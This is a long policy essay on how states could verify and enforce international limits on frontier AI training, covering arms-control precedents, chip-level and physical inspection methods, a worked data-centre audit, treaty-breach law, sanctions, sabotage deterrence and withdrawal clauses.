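A satellite can find a large data centre, but it cannot tell whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspecting the chips could expose secrets, because they hold the model's weights, the numbers that a developer sets during training and that a thief would need to copy the model.

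The historical record fits the theory, but part of the evidence is what officials said when they refused inspection, and a government that dislikes a limit can also cite secrecy as an excuse.

### Missiles, reactors and laboratories

The Soviet Union resisted intrusive inspections of its territory for most of the Cold War. The intermediate-range missiles covered by the INF Treaty travelled on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily lose track of, so in the talks of 1980–83 the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar.

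In the 1985–87 talks on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States asked for access to only one Soviet missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made at the same site. American officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations but thought it could not hide enough to matter. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987.

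Better technology was only part of the explanation. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet political leaders had concluded that their generals were using secrecy mostly to hide waste and incompetence. Vaynman has since argued that political change inside a rival, such as a new leader, can persuade a state to risk intensive verification even though it expects deception. If so, how much access a state will tolerate depends on who governs it as well as on what it has to hide.

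The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects far more widely. States without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the agency checks their accounts with visits, seals and cameras. It aims to detect the diversion of enough material for about one bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium, within a month if the material is in a form that a state could quickly use. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside its declared activities. The agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, under which a state declares much more and inspectors can take environmental samples and visit undeclared places at short notice. About 140 states have brought it into force.

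Most of these states give up few military secrets, because the inspectors mainly visit civilian plants. Coe and Vaynman point out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not military bases. The recognised nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, do not have to open their weapons sites to inspectors. Finland's president would like an AI body modelled on the IAEA, but an AI inspectorate would have to inspect a great power's most sensitive facilities, which the IAEA has never had to do.

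The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a very large secret weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged in 1992. When anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no international body had the right to investigate.

Governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to add declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not reliably expose cheats but would endanger the secrets of American biodefence laboratories and drug companies. If that was right, the visits would have failed both of Coe and Vaynman's requirements. This can happen when a small laboratory could use similar equipment to make either a vaccine or a weapon. Supporters of the protocol thought limited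 visits would still have been better than none, but the convention continued without any after 2001.

AI chips are easier to count than microbes, but what people do with them is almost as ambiguous as work in a biology laboratory.

### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, studied how states could check rules on work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. They divide the problem into four claims:

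1. The declared work took place as the operator described it.
2. That work followed the rules.
3. The declared data centres did no other work on a large scale.
4. Nobody has a large number of chips outside the declared data centres.

A state that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught, so strong evidence for three of the claims is worth little if the evidence for the fourth is weak.

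All four depend on declarations of who owns the chips, where they are and what they have been used for. A rival with a registry of locations would know where to aim its missiles, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

The fourth claim is hard to check because millions of chips are already in use and nobody has tracked them centrally. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends following chips from the factory rather than relying on a search for secret data centres. New chips are much easier to follow, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones.

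### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each is a set of methods that could support all four claims on its own if it worked fully.

**Security features in the chips.** A chip can be designed to start only if it is running approved basic software, and that software can sign a record of which code and data produced a model. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties put encrypted data into a program that both have checked, so that neither sees the other's secrets. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic. But an inspector has to trust the chip, and researchers have repeatedly broken such protections. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own products of this kind and a competitor's. Replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

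Network taps are separate devices that could copy a random sample of the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Engineers could add some versions to existing equipment, but the strongest would require redesigning the hardware that connects the chips.

**Physical sensors.** A chip often draws power in a different pattern when it is training a model than when it is doing other work. A determined government could probably disguise training with a modest loss of efficiency, so power readings alone are weak evidence. Scher and Thiergart suggest first letting an inspector read the code for the operator's usual permitted work and recording the power pattern as it runs. The inspector would need to see the code again only if the pattern changed.

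OpenAI named 287 of its contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its Gemini models. A violation would be hard to keep secret among that many people. A formal whistleblower programme could let employees see part of what their employer had declared, meet inspectors regularly in person and report anonymously for a reward.

In interviews, staff may unintentionally reveal a violation, for example by giving conflicting accounts. Negotiators can protect other secrets by agreeing on a short list of permitted questions. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

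National intelligence agencies can use spies, intercepted messages and cyber operations without the consent of the state being monitored. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of violations from these agencies rather than from its own work. But other members of an agreement may be unable to check what an intelligence agency tells them, and the agency may withhold information to protect its sources.

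Whistleblowers and interviews would be weakest against a small, closely watched team. They would also become less useful if AI systems took over more of the research, because fewer people would know about a violation.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and searches for hidden sites as supplements because a careful state could evade them. The table combines their assessments with Scher and Thiergart's estimates of how long governments would need to design and introduce each method.

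| Method | What it can show | Secrets at risk | Readiness and estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and facility declarations | Who says they own which chips, and where | The location and size of a country's computing capacity | Technically simple, under 1 year |
| Inspections of declared data centres | That the declared chips are there, and with cameras, that they stay there | The site's layout and security | Technically simple, under 1 year, or under 2 with joint monitoring of the gates |
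| Satellite images | Possible undeclared data centres or power plants | Little that rivals cannot already see | Available, under 1 year |
| Chip security features | Which model, code and data produced a result | Weights and code, if the protection fails | Early versions exist, perhaps 3–5 years for thoroughly secure chips |
| Network taps and secure monitoring devices | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | The data passing between chips | In development, 2–5 years |
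| Power and other sensors | Whether chips are as busy as the operator claims | When and how heavily the operator uses its chips, plus code during calibration | Needs testing, under 2 years |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Anything else that staff know | Usable with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including at hidden sites | The host's other secrets and the agency's own sources | In use already |

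Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these time estimates, which assume political will like that of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Funding has been scarce. Baker and colleagues found grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of secure monitoring devices and expected another $2–10 million for related hardware.

Scher and Thiergart stress that more access can often make up for missing technology. An inspector who reads the code does not need a secure chip to report what the code does. As a result, the methods available soonest tend to expose the most, and better devices would mainly help by letting inspectors learn the same facts while seeing less.

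Some devices could also block prohibited work as well as reveal it. For instance, a chip might stop running unless a regulator regularly renewed its licence. An inspection device intrudes on a state, but a licence that foreigners can withhold also gives them authority over the state's computing. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of such a lock. For a government that rejects outside authority, leaving out the lock would be safer.

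### Checking one data centre

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and a declared data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Over 100 days, it has 24 million chip-hours. At 40% of full speed, a run that reached the limit would take about 6.9 million of them. Inspectors can therefore rule out a prohibited run without accounting for every hour, as long as they show that the unexplained hours are too few to complete one.

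They begin by comparing the serial numbers of 100 chips, chosen at random, with the register. If 5% of the declared chips were missing, this sample would have a 99.4% chance of revealing it. Cameras then make sure that nobody moves or replaces the chips between visits. The operator accounts for the 24 million chip-hours like this:

| Declared use | Chip-hours (millions) | How inspectors check it |
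|---|---|---|
| Answering customers | 16.9 | Limits on the connections between groups of chips |
| One permitted training run | 4.5 | Repeating random parts of the run |
| Repairs and idle time | 1.6 | Power readings |
| Unexplained | 1.0 | No check available |

An operator that uses 7,040 chips to answer customers divides them into 55 groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow connections to the outside. The slow connections can carry text to customers, but large-scale training normally requires thousands of chips to exchange far more data. One group working alone for 100 days could perform only about 4.4 × 10^23 operations. Inspectors can check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code or weights. Scher and Thiergart think governments could introduce this method within a year, though it would hamper services that send images or video, and progress in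 training over slow connections could defeat it.

The operator says the permitted training run used 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches 4.5 million chip-hours at 40% of full speed. The operator saved copies of the model at regular intervals during the run. Inspectors choose 30 of these intervals at random and repeat the training from one saved copy to the next to see whether they get nearly the same result. If a tenth of all the intervals were false and repeating the training always exposed a false one, the inspectors would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

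The checks run in a small cluster of computers that both sides trust. The inspecting side supplies and guards the machines, while the host controls the building, its communications and everything that people carry out. The host may also need to shield the room against radio signals. The model's weights enter the cluster, but the only information that leaves is whether each interval passed.

**Repairs and idle time.** Power meters confirm that the chips drew too little electricity to be training.

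At 40% of full speed, the remaining 1.0 million chip-hours amount to 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Even if the operator had secretly used them to extend its permitted run, the total would be 7.9 × 10^24, below the limit of 10^25. If 2.5 million hours had been unexplained, the total could have passed the limit, and the inspectors could not have cleared the site.

The calculation is approximate. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that needs 10^25 operations may involve 1.5 × 10^25. An operator could also have trained at more than 40% of full speed. Inspectors would therefore want a wider margin than this example has. They would also have to add up the unexplained hours across the country, because ten data centres with 1.0 million each would together have enough for a prohibited run.

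Repeating parts of a training run is the least mature step and would take an estimated one to five years to develop. Until it works, a host could choose between letting an inspector read the training code, dividing those chips into small groups too, and switching them off. With a review every 100 days, inspectors might not discover a violation until more than three months after it began, so the cameras and network limits would have to operate continuously.

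### Who inspects, and how much they see

American and Chinese inspectors could check each other's sites, as American and Soviet inspectors did under the INF Treaty. Each side would look hard for violations but would suspect the other's inspectors of spying. An international agency might seem less threatening, but it would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major state. Baker and colleagues mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

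International inspections can be used for national spying. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors searched Iraq for weapons of mass destruction. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting against Saddam Hussein. Iraqi officials obstructed visits to his palaces and to the office that handled his personal security, which had also hidden weapons programmes. Many American officials took this as a sign that he was still hiding something, although Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996. An AI inspectorate would need strict rules against passing information to national intelligence services, and governments should not treat every refusal of access as proof of cheating.

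**Managed access** is the usual way to handle such refusals. The host may restrict what inspectors see in a sensitive place, but it still has to help them answer the question that brought them there. The Additional Protocol allows it for nuclear sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host can cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose a random selection of rooms instead of entering all of them. For an AI data centre, the terms might be:

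- Inspectors may count chips and read serial numbers, but the host may cover screens and unrelated equipment.
- Inspectors choose which racks to examine, and the host chooses the route to them.
- Both countries use the same instruments, built to a published design, and each may take apart a random sample to look for hidden functions.
- Test results leave the site only as short answers in an agreed format.
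- If the host closes a room, it must offer another way to settle the question within a fixed time.

These terms would be hardest to apply to military data centres. The MIRI draft proposes automated monitoring instead of an exemption, which could mean cameras at the gates, power meters and limits on network connections. The host would reveal roughly how many chips its armed forces use, but not what for.

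Under equal rules, one side could still learn more than the other. During the Cold War, American officials believed Moscow could already learn a great deal from their open society, so they favoured inspections more than the Soviet Union did. Washington might make the same argument about China today, though American AI companies have become more secretive. Negotiators could therefore compare how much each side would learn from a verification method, given what it already knows, instead of just matching the number of visits.

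## Responding when a state breaks the agreement

Suppose inspectors find that a data centre's operator cannot explain 2.5 million chip-hours, enough to hide a prohibited training run. The other parties must then decide whether this is a breach, who may respond, and how. Negotiators can settle most of this in advance, but few penalties work well against the United States or China.

### Who decides that there was a breach

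Inspectors can report that chip-hours are unaccounted for without ruling on whether a government cheated, and a state that rejects outside authority will accept such inspectors more easily than a court. But the parties may then disagree for years about whether the state broke the agreement. American satellites spotted a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in 1983, but the Soviet Union did not admit until 1989 that the radar violated the ABM Treaty.

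An agreement can shorten such arguments by listing events that will be treated as a breach unless the host proves there was none. The list might include missing a deadline for access, or having more unexplained chip-hours than a prohibited run would need. Each government could then respond without waiting for proof of what the chips were doing.

### What the law permits

Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention* allows states to suspend or end a treaty after a material breach. A breach is material if a state unlawfully repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. A prohibited training run would qualify, but a late report probably would not. If the treaty has only two parties, the other party may end it or suspend all or part of it.

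When a treaty has more than two parties, all the parties other than the violator must agree before they can end it or suspend it collectively, so one state friendly to the violator can block them. A state specially affected by the breach may still suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any party may suspend its own obligations if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". Breach of a limit on frontier training would fit this description well, since one secret programme could endanger every state that had kept to the limit.

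The default procedure under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is slow. Except in cases of special urgency, a state that wants to suspend or end a treaty over a breach must give notice and wait at least three months. If another party objects, they must seek a peaceful solution, and a party can start formal conciliation only after twelve months without one. This would take far too long if a secret programme could gain a permanent lead in six months. The convention allows a treaty to set its own rules on breach, so negotiators can agree on shorter deadlines. Another reason to do so is that the United States never ratified the convention and might dispute whether the waiting period binds it.

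Under Article 45, a state that knows about a breach but behaves as if the treaty were still fully in force may lose the right to suspend it. Protesting early therefore protects a government's legal position even when the government is not ready to act.

Countermeasures are a different remedy, in which an injured state temporarily breaks an obligation it owes to the violator, including one under another treaty, to make the violator comply. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, the injured state must normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate first. Its response must be proportionate and as reversible as possible, and it may not involve force. A state may also take unfriendly steps that break no obligation, such as cancelling a visit. Lawyers call this retorsion, and a state may use it even if the other state has not broken any obligation.

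The International Court of Justice applied the law strictly in a 1997 case about dams on the Danube. Hungary had abandoned its share of the work, so Czechoslovakia began building a substitute on its own territory. Hungary declared the treaty terminated in May 1992. The Court found this premature, because Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the river that October. It also ruled that the diversion was not a lawful countermeasure, because taking most of the water was disproportionate to Hungary's breach. By the Court's reasoning on when a breach occurs, a state that builds a data centre large enough for a prohibited training run has not yet broken a limit on training. Negotiators who want to allow an earlier response would have to prohibit the preparations too.

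### Money and trade in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol combines trade restrictions with payments. Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with non-members, and since 1991 a fund has paid more than $4 billion to help developing countries comply.

In 1995 Russia and several other former communist states warned that they would miss the January 1996 deadline for ending production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). The other parties restricted Russia's CFC exports and tied international funding to its progress. Russia objected to the trade restrictions, but it accepted money to close its factories and stopped production at the end of 2000, five years late. Russia had admitted the problem and lacked the means to solve it, which is the situation the managerial school expects.

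A later case involved hidden violations in China. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although production should have ended. Campaigners found Chinese factories using the chemical to make insulating foam, and measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell sharply without any international penalty.

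This is encouraging, because a great power corrected a breach after outsiders exposed it. But the culprits were apparently companies breaking Chinese law, so the government could act without admitting to cheating. It also had little to gain from the illegal foam. A government might likewise stop a company's secret AI programme once outsiders exposed it, but it probably would not stop one it had ordered itself.

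### Snapback sanctions on Iran

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lifted UN sanctions in return for limits on its nuclear programme. Under a procedure called snapback, any participant could notify the Security Council of a serious failure to meet commitments, and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran.

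Snapback offered no protection against a breach by the United States. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the main limits. Iran's most effective remaining response was to stop complying itself. It began exceeding the limits a year later, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, when the agreement permitted 3.67%.

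In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback after leaving the agreement. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected that it no longer had the right to do so, and the Council took no action. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. Only four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, so the sanctions returned a month after the trigger, three weeks before the power to restore them would have expired. Russia and China called the restoration invalid and refused to recognise the sanctions.

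An AI agreement could copy the voting rule by ending a violator's benefits unless the parties vote to continue them. But governments would still have to carry out this automatic penalty, and in an agreement between equals, each side must be able to take a benefit away from the other, which Iran could not do to the United States.

### Trade rulings and the Security Council

The WTO authorises a government that wins a dispute to retaliate, and the threat of retaliation once worked even against the United States. In November 2003 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against American steel tariffs. The European Union had prepared tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, and President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs the next month.

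The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body stopped functioning in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments in protest at what it considered judicial overreach. A government that loses before a panel can now appeal to a body with no members, and the ruling never takes effect. The United States did this in October 2020, after a panel found that its tariffs on Chinese goods broke the rules. The European Union, China and others have set up a substitute appeals process among themselves, but the United States has not joined it.

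When WTO panels ruled against American steel and aluminium tariffs in 2022, the United States replied that the WTO had no authority to review its national security decisions. A government would probably say the same if an international body ruled against its most important AI training run. Negotiators cannot prevent this, but they can write the agreement so that findings take effect during an appeal and someone else appoints adjudicators to vacant seats if the parties do not.

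Security Council action against a permanent member is even weaker, because that member can veto resolutions. In October 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with the International Court of Justice's judgment in favour of Nicaragua. In February 2022 eleven members supported a resolution against Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but Russia vetoed it. The General Assembly then voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw, but the demand was not binding. A coalition of governments imposed the main penalties, freezing roughly $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves and restricting exports to Russia. The penalties were costly for Russia but did not end the war.

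### Why chip controls are a weak penalty for cheating

Restricting access to AI chips is the obvious economic penalty for breaking an AI agreement. The United States already uses chip controls heavily. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a US rule of 16 November 2026 that requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if a data centre starts serving such companies.

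The threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Under the earlier assumptions, that many chips would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days and need more than a year to reach a limit of 10^25. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates and notes exceptions for some buyers.

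The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce promised "countermeasures" to protect national sovereignty. China can apply its own pressure through rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. It dominates their processing, and in October 2025 it announced broad controls on exporting them.

Washington had allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, an older chip, to China, but Beijing let few in. About 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong, and several major internet companies had each received only about 10,000 (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that companies had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. The Straits Times reports that Bessent described "a paucity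 of orders" as China built its own chip industry, though he thought that industry was probably many years behind. Nvidia had still sold $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. In November it announced that it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason.

A threat to cut off a state's chip supply deters cheating only if the state would receive chips by complying. In the starting case of the earlier two-state model, a state gains by cheating only if detection takes more than 13 months. If chip supplies add 1 a month to a state's payoff until the other side discovers its cheating, that limit rises to 17 months. If the United States withholds chips for competitive reasons whether or not China complies, the limit stays at 13 months.

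China would also have to believe that chip supplies would continue if it kept the agreement. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* describes an American official pressing staff to approve sales faster, yet the same department tightened its rules that November. It released the new rule as Trump left to meet Xi, and according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), he often makes technology threats before such meetings. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that access depends more on trade talks and American politics than on Chinese conduct. Each new restriction also gives China more reason to replace American chips, which weakens the next threat.

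Chip controls also work slowly, because chips already in a data centre keep working. They would be more useful as a penalty if an agreement required set deliveries every quarter and both governments kept those deliveries out of their trade disputes. The United States would have to accept that the chips would speed up Chinese work that the agreement permits.

### Threatening to disable a rival's project

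A state might instead stop a prohibited project itself. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). States would threaten to corrupt the training or damage the data centres of any project that seemed about to give a rival sole control of superintelligence. They could make this threat without a treaty, but it could also help enforce one. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) responds to the proposal's main critics.

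The argument starts from the premise that one state could turn a small lead into overwhelming power, most plausibly through "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better ones. Peter Wildeford has objected that the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a few months could be enough once research runs at machine speed. Nobody has observed such a jump, so the disagreement rests on forecasts.

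They also assume that rivals will recognise the danger and prepare to act. Some critics doubt that governments have that much foresight. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that spying on rivals and preparing cyberattacks is routine work for intelligence and military agencies. This is a good reason to expect agencies to have plans, but it doesn't show that a president would order an attack on a nuclear-armed state.

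Rivals would have to detect the project in time, and the difficulty of doing so may be the proposal's greatest weakness. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, because new algorithms matter too. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised American officials in January 2025 for this reason. Work may also be spread across many laboratories, and a breakthrough could come too fast for spies to report it. The United States might mistake a Chinese stockpile of chips, meant only for a national cloud service, for a secret programme. If each side fears being attacked first, both have a reason to strike early.

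Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. They expect recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to respond, and they want states to add verification. Their first point is fair, but a state that relies on sabotage would still have to find the data centre and judge the project correctly at the time it acts.

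Sabotage must also be feasible. Hendrycks and Khoja think it is, because frontier data centres are huge and hot, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to covert sabotage, only missile threats would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. But weak security would also help criminals steal a model.

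A threat of sabotage may not deter a state even if it can be carried out. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND's Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out that a state loses its programme whether it stops or is sabotaged. If success is worth 50 and a lost programme is worth 0, continuing with a 90% chance of sabotage is still worth 5, before subtracting the cost of the programme. The threat therefore has to include some further harm, which makes retaliation more likely.

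Hendrycks and Khoja say the proposal can help even if a rival continues. The rival has to spend money on protection, and by ignoring small acts of sabotage it reveals its intentions before anyone takes a larger step. This is plausible if both sides read the signals the same way. But a government whose data centre fails without explanation may interpret the failure as an accident, a criminal attack or the start of a war.

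Critics also object that a race has no clear red line, meaning a point at which everyone knows an attack would follow. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* treats a clearly communicated red line as a normal part of deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja propose recursion as the line and argue that some ambiguity is useful, since no rival has tested exactly which cyberattack would bring American nuclear retaliation. But states can easily avoid destroying a power grid, whereas companies have commercial reasons to move towards recursion by automating a little more research each year. A treaty limit would be a clearer red line than recursion.

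Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja defend them as self-defence against a bid for total power. The UN Charter allows force in response to an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation, and a training run is hard to describe as an armed attack. Secret sabotage that fell short of force would still have to meet the legal conditions for a countermeasure.

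Hendrycks and Khoja compare their proposal to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer account for its enriched uranium. An attack on a data centre could likewise end inspections when they mattered most. Unlike the United States and China, Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Sabotage is therefore a poor penalty to write into an agreement, although both governments will probably prepare for it.

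### When the violator is a great power

Against the United States or China, three responses remain reasonably credible. The other parties can publish the evidence, withhold benefits that the agreement provides, and stop restraining themselves to the same extent. None of these needs a court or the violator's consent. For the unexplained 2.5 million chip-hours, an agreement could set this illustrative timetable:

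| Time after the inspectors' report | Response |
|---|---|
| 7 days | The host must offer another way to account for the hours |
| 14 days | The inspectors publish their findings, and no party can veto this |
| 21 days | Chip deliveries and other benefits stop unless both governments vote to continue them |
| 45 days | The other state may carry out one training run of the size it suspects |
| 90 days | The other state may suspend the whole agreement |

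Responding to the suspected run with a matching one resembles Barrett's Getting-Even strategy, but it will not appeal to a government that accepted the limit because it feared losing control of AI, since a second dangerous run would add to the risk. The first response should therefore be to withdraw the agreement's benefits, which means the agreement needs to include benefits that both great powers would miss.

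These responses could still fail if the violator expected a permanent lead. States can make cheating less tempting beforehand by making themselves harder to exploit. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend greater resilience to deter conflict over AI. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, similarly prefers resilience and mutual restraint to threats of preventive war. Better protection for power grids, military networks and nuclear forces would make a secret lead less valuable. In the two-state model, if the monthly payoff from cheating fell from 5 to 4, the longest tolerable detection lag would rise from 13 months to 21.

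## Providing for withdrawal and expiry

A government that no longer wants to limit its AI developers can often stop without violating a treaty, because many treaties let a state leave after giving notice, and many end on a fixed date. These rules protect sovereignty by letting a government recover the freedom it gave up, but they also make its promise less reliable for the other parties.

### How an exit right helps and hurts

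In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the American legal scholar Laurence Helfer distinguishes between leaving a treaty and breaching it. A state that leaves lawfully announces its withdrawal publicly and must keep complying until the notice period ends, which gives the other parties time to prepare.

Helfer argues that a right to withdraw leads more states to join an agreement, and may lead them to accept deeper commitments, because they can leave if it turns out badly. Once they have joined, however, governments may leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Their partners then have less reason to invest in an agreement that may not last. Under an AI agreement, a country that expected its rival to leave might keep spare chips ready for a large training run, which would in turn worry the rival.

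A long notice period should keep most of the insurance that a right to withdraw provides while preventing sudden moves, as *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) argues for environmental treaties. But it can also tempt a state to cheat instead of leaving lawfully. Suppose that in the earlier two-state model, new technology raises the payoff from open racing to 3.5 a month, more than the 3 from mutual restraint. At δ = 0.95, leaving lawfully is worth 68.1 with four months' notice and 65.4 with twelve, while cheating that takes one month to discover is worth 71.5. A longer notice period therefore needs a stronger penalty for breach. To make lawful exit the better choice, the parties would have to impose an extra loss on a cheater of about 3.4 with four months' notice and 6.1 with twelve.

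*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) found exit clauses in 60% of a random sample of 142 agreements. Almost all the human rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. Helfer (2012) notes in *Terminating Treaties* that most of the sampled agreements are between two states. An earlier survey found exit clauses in nearly 90% of treaties registered between 1967 and 1971. Fixed terms are also common. Over 80% of economic agreements have an end date, according to *(Re)discovering the continent* (Koremenos, 2016).

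States seldom use their exit rights. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. States had left only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded in that period. These figures exclude threats to leave, which can be effective. In the 1970s and 1980s the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, to press them to change, and later rejoined both.

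### The default rules

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Article 56 covers treaties that have no clause on ending or leaving. A state may withdraw from such a treaty only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and it must give at least twelve months' notice.

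The "nature of the treaty" is a vague test because the drafters disagreed. Helfer recounts that Humphrey Waldock, who prepared a draft for the International Law Commission, wanted states to be free to leave alliances and agreements on technical cooperation, but not disarmament treaties. On that view, a government could probably leave an agreement on common AI tests but not one that limits training. Negotiators can avoid this dispute by writing an exit clause into the agreement.

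Leaving out an exit clause doesn't reliably keep states in an agreement. The WHO's constitution had none, but the Soviet Union and eight allies left in the mid-twentieth century. They returned within a few years and agreed to treat their absence as a pause in participation.

Article 62 allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties that remain. *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) notes that legal scholars disagree about how the rule applies in practice. In the 1997 Danube dams case, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use the rule.

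*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that the rule might apply if a state outside an AI agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. This is doubtful, because negotiators would almost certainly discuss that danger and could not easily claim later that they had not foreseen it.

Under Article 70, a state that withdraws from a treaty has no further duties under it but remains responsible for earlier violations. A government could not escape responsibility for a secret training run by withdrawing after inspectors found it.

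### How arms control treaties have ended

Arms control treaties usually let a state leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. The state has to name the events and explain its decision to the other parties, but they have no power to reject the explanation. Helfer notes that the state itself decides whether the events meet the description.

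Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) uses this wording and requires a state to give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed that only one day remained. Finke points out that many members do not recognise this withdrawal and that the United States considers North Korea in violation of the treaty. Their objections did not stop North Korea from testing a nuclear bomb in 2006, using plutonium from a reactor it had operated as a member.

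A state could likewise leave an AI agreement and keep the chips it had received for complying. Some investment treaties suggest a partial remedy: they protect existing investments for ten to twenty years after the treaty ends. An AI agreement could similarly keep delivered chips under inspection for several years after a state leaves. The state might still expel the inspectors, as North Korea did in December 2002, but that would breach a legal duty and alert the other parties that something had changed.

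The United States announced in December 2001 that it would leave the ABM Treaty in six months. President George W. Bush argued that the treaty prevented the country from developing defences against missile attacks by terrorists and "rogue" states. Russia called the decision a mistake. Even so, the two presidents signed a new treaty on nuclear warheads in May 2002, before the withdrawal took effect. The new treaty did not restore the limits on missile defence.

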